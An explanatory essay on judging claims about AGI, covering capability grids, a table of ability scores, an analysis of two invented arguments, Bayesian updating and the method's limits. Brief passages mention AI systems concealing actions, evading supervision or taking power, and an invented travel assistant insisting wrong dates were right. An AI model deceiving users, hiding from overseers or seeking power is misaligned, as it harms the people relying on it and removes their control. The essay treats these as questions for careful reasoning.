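In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others. They therefore rated the models "Emerging AGI" overall. No public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level they consider closest to most earlier definitions of AGI. These ratings are now three years old, so we can't use them to classify current models.

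The grid can still be misunderstood. Morris and colleagues rated the systems of the time "Competent" only for a subset of tasks, but Krakauer reports that the grid classed them as "Competent" narrow AI and not as any level of AGI. The name "Emerging AGI" can also mislead because it suggests that AGI is on its way, when a system could qualify by doing most things about as well as an unskilled person.

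*Unsocial Intelligence* objects that the scheme claims to offer a neutral common language but does not require physical tasks, although these are no harder to test than mental ones. Morris and colleagues observe that robots lag behind other AI, which explains why a system would fail physical tasks but not why the failure shouldn't count.

A bigger difficulty is that the grid was published without a test for placing systems on it. Morris and colleagues say their placements are approximate and a firm classification would need a standard set of tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, says empirical grounding is still lacking and proposes a list of human cognitive abilities for an AGI to match.

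Hendrycks and colleagues' *A Definition of AGI*, which gives ten abilities equal weight, comes closer to providing a test. It adapts its tasks from those psychologists use to test people. To check long-term memory, for instance, someone might ask a system about a film they showed it the previous weekend. The paper lists tasks rather than fixed questions, so anyone can check a system by hand with the best tests available. The standard is what a well-educated person can typically do, not the combined knowledge of all such people.

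The table gives the scores they published in October 2025, with a maximum of 10 for each ability.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
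| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The most interesting finding about GPT-5 is that it got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. A headline that reported only its total score would leave this out. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, thinks that weighting all abilities equally hides how serious such a gap is, and doubts that we should call a system generally intelligent if it cannot retain anything from one session to the next. He says current models only imitate lasting memory, by taking in huge amounts of text at once or looking things up in outside records.

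This is a good objection to the total as a measure of general intelligence, but imitation may be enough to make a system dangerous. GPT-6 Astra did well at ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games while carrying forward only the notes it had saved. A system might manage a long attack on a company's computers in the same way. But better marks for judging music would raise a system's total without making it more dangerous. A reader judging a risk argument should therefore look at the scores for the abilities the harm requires and ignore the total.

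Morris and colleagues suggest that a system could be dangerous if it acquired strong knowledge of chemical engineering before it became good at ethical reasoning. They want developers to publish the mixture of levels for each model. An overall level or a percentage would not show such a combination.

### Two arguments taken apart

The following warning and dismissal are both invented.

> An AI has found a flaw that experts had overlooked for ten years in the software that runs thousands of hospitals. AI is now smarter than the people who are supposed to keep it in check. We are going to lose control of it.

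> An AI booked a family's flights for the wrong year and then insisted that the dates were right. AI is less intelligent than a trainee on her first day at a travel agency. It is not going to take control of anything.

The first step is to replace the warning's terms with what they refer to. "An AI" is a language model that a security company ran with tools for testing software, and "more intelligent" means better at finding flaws in that kind of software. "It" in the last sentence presumably refers to later, more capable systems. To escape control, those systems would have to be better than people at several things the warning doesn't mention, such as concealing their actions.

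In the dismissal, "an AI" is an assistant on a travel website, which may run on a cheaper model than the best available. "Less intelligent" means worse at checking dates and admitting a mistake. "It" refers to AI in general, including systems nobody has built.

To separate the two uses of "AI", we can write AI<sub>1</sub> for the system in the story and AI<sub>2</sub> for the systems in the conclusion. The warning becomes "AI<sub>1</sub> is better than experts at finding flaws, so we will lose control of AI<sub>2</sub>." The dismissal becomes "AI<sub>1</sub> is worse than a trainee at handling dates, so AI<sub>2</sub> will not take control." Neither argument gives any information about AI<sub>2</sub>. By Stoneham's test, this does not yet make either speaker guilty of equivocation, since each may have a further premise that they could defend.

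The reader has to supply that premise, and should choose the most defensible one the speaker would accept. For the warning, the premise might be that the training which makes models better at finding flaws also makes them better at evading supervision, and that supervision is improving more slowly. For the dismissal, it might be that systems that make mistakes like this cannot carry out the plans needed to take control, and that developers will not get rid of such mistakes.

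Some evidence supports the warning's premise. Huan and colleagues found that rewarding a model for correct answers in mathematics also improved its coding, so skills can spread from one kind of task to another. In 2026, AI agents also reached real systems during tests. But neither finding shows that supervision is falling behind. To judge that, a reader would want to know how often supervisors catch models that try to hide something, and whether they are catching more or fewer than last year.

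The dismissal's premise has evidence on both sides. A system that often makes mistakes without noticing would struggle with a plan that takes months. Some mistakes also persist across models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero out of four for avoiding made-up facts in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests. But models have quickly overcome other weaknesses that looked just as basic, such as their early inability to play ARC-AGI-3's games.

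The last step is to list the abilities that each conclusion requires. On Carlsmith's account, a system that took power from people permanently would have to make plans and understand what power would allow it to do. Finding flaws in software is only one of the skills it could use, so the hospital result is a small part of the case that people could lose control of AI. The same result is much better evidence for the less dramatic conclusion that criminals with access to such a model could shut down hospitals, which would require little more than the flaw, a way to exploit it and someone who wanted to do it.

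A system could take control without being able to book flights, but it would probably need to be reliable over many steps, so the booking mistake is some evidence that this assistant could not do it. The mistake is no reason for hospitals to worry less about attacks, because an attacker can let a model fail a thousand times and needs it to succeed only once, whereas the family needed the right dates on the first attempt. The dismissal and the warning do give good reasons to check our tickets and to update hospital software.

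### How far one result should move a reader

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that general AI is near, meaning that within five years a machine will be able to do almost any job a person can do at a keyboard. She then learns that a program has beaten the best human players at a new strategy game. She thinks the chance of such a victory was 90% if general AI is near and 60% if it is not, because developers can build a good game program either way.

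We can work out how much she should change her mind by imagining 1,000 possible worlds that match her beliefs. General AI is near in 100 of them, and a program wins the game in 90 of those. It is not near in the other 900, and a program wins in 540 of those. She now knows she is in one of the 630 worlds where a program wins. General AI is near in 90 of them, so her estimate should rise from 10% to about 14%.

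Suppose she had instead learned that one system, with no special training, had taught itself several very different office jobs from their manuals. She gives this a probability of 0.8 if general AI is near and 0.2 if it is not. It therefore happens in 80 of the 100 worlds where general AI is near and 180 of the 900 where it is not. General AI is near in 80 of those 260 worlds, or about 31%.

The general formula is

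new probability = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Here *p* is the probability she started with, *a* is the chance of the result if general AI is near, and *b* is the chance of the result if it is not. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*. That ratio is four for the office result and one and a half for the game result, so the office result is stronger evidence even though its *a* is lower. People who find a victory impressive are often thinking only about *a*. They should also consider how likely the victory would be if general AI were not near.

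That second number is often the one experts disagree about. When Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as support for his view and Hanson called it one more useful tool, they disagreed largely about how surprising such a program would be if general AI were still far off.

The same method applies to failures. If the game program had lost or the office system had failed, the reader's estimate should have fallen from 10% to about 3%. So a failure can be fairly strong evidence even when a success would have been weak evidence. The wrong flight dates should hardly change her estimate, because cheap assistants might well make such mistakes even if general AI were near.

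She also has to be careful when combining results. If five independent victories each had a ratio of 1.5, together they would raise her estimate from 10% to about 46%. But if the same method won all five games, she should have expected the last four after seeing the first, whether or not general AI was near, so those four would add very little. Newspapers tend to report victories and ignore failed attempts, so five reported victories may come from a much less impressive record.

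These figures are chances that general AI is near, not chances of disaster. If she thinks people would have a one-in-five chance of losing control of it, the office result raises her estimate of the chance of losing control this way from 2% to about 6%.

### Where the procedure fails

People can use the replacement step to demand definitions forever. This began to happen in the comments on *Taboo Your Words*, where a reader asked someone to explain "Friendly AI", meaning AI that would reliably be good for humanity, without the word "friendly". Another commenter described it as a process that steers the universe towards "shared strong attractors in human high-level reflective aspiration". The first reader then forbade "shared", "strong" and "attractor" and asked again. The request was reasonable because the answer was so obscure, but each new answer would contain more words to forbid. Yudkowsky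 conceded that the technique fails when an explanation needs groundwork, as in explaining calculus to someone who has not learned algebra.

A company could delay a law on superintelligence by objecting to every definition the law's supporters offered. A campaigner could likewise reject every definition of "safe" offered by a company that called its product safe. It is reasonable to stop debating definitions once both sides can name a possible observation that would count for one of them and against the other. For example, nobody has to define intelligence to find out whether a model can break into a hospital's computers.

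The procedure also cannot show whether the linking premise is true. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disagreements about whether AGI will transform society are mostly about history and technological change. People differ over whether intelligence must be biological, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what course technology takes in the long run. Kurzweil, for instance, accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but believes that another always takes over, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Two people could agree about every test score and definition and still disagree about whether AI will continue to improve after present methods stop working.

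Fisher and Severini also report that Geoffrey Hinton attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". They go too far if they mean that technical evidence has little bearing on the dispute. METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving is relevant to the next year or two, but much less relevant to the next twenty years, and some linking premises cover periods that long. A reader who has carefully followed all five steps may still have a clear premise that nobody can yet confirm or refute.
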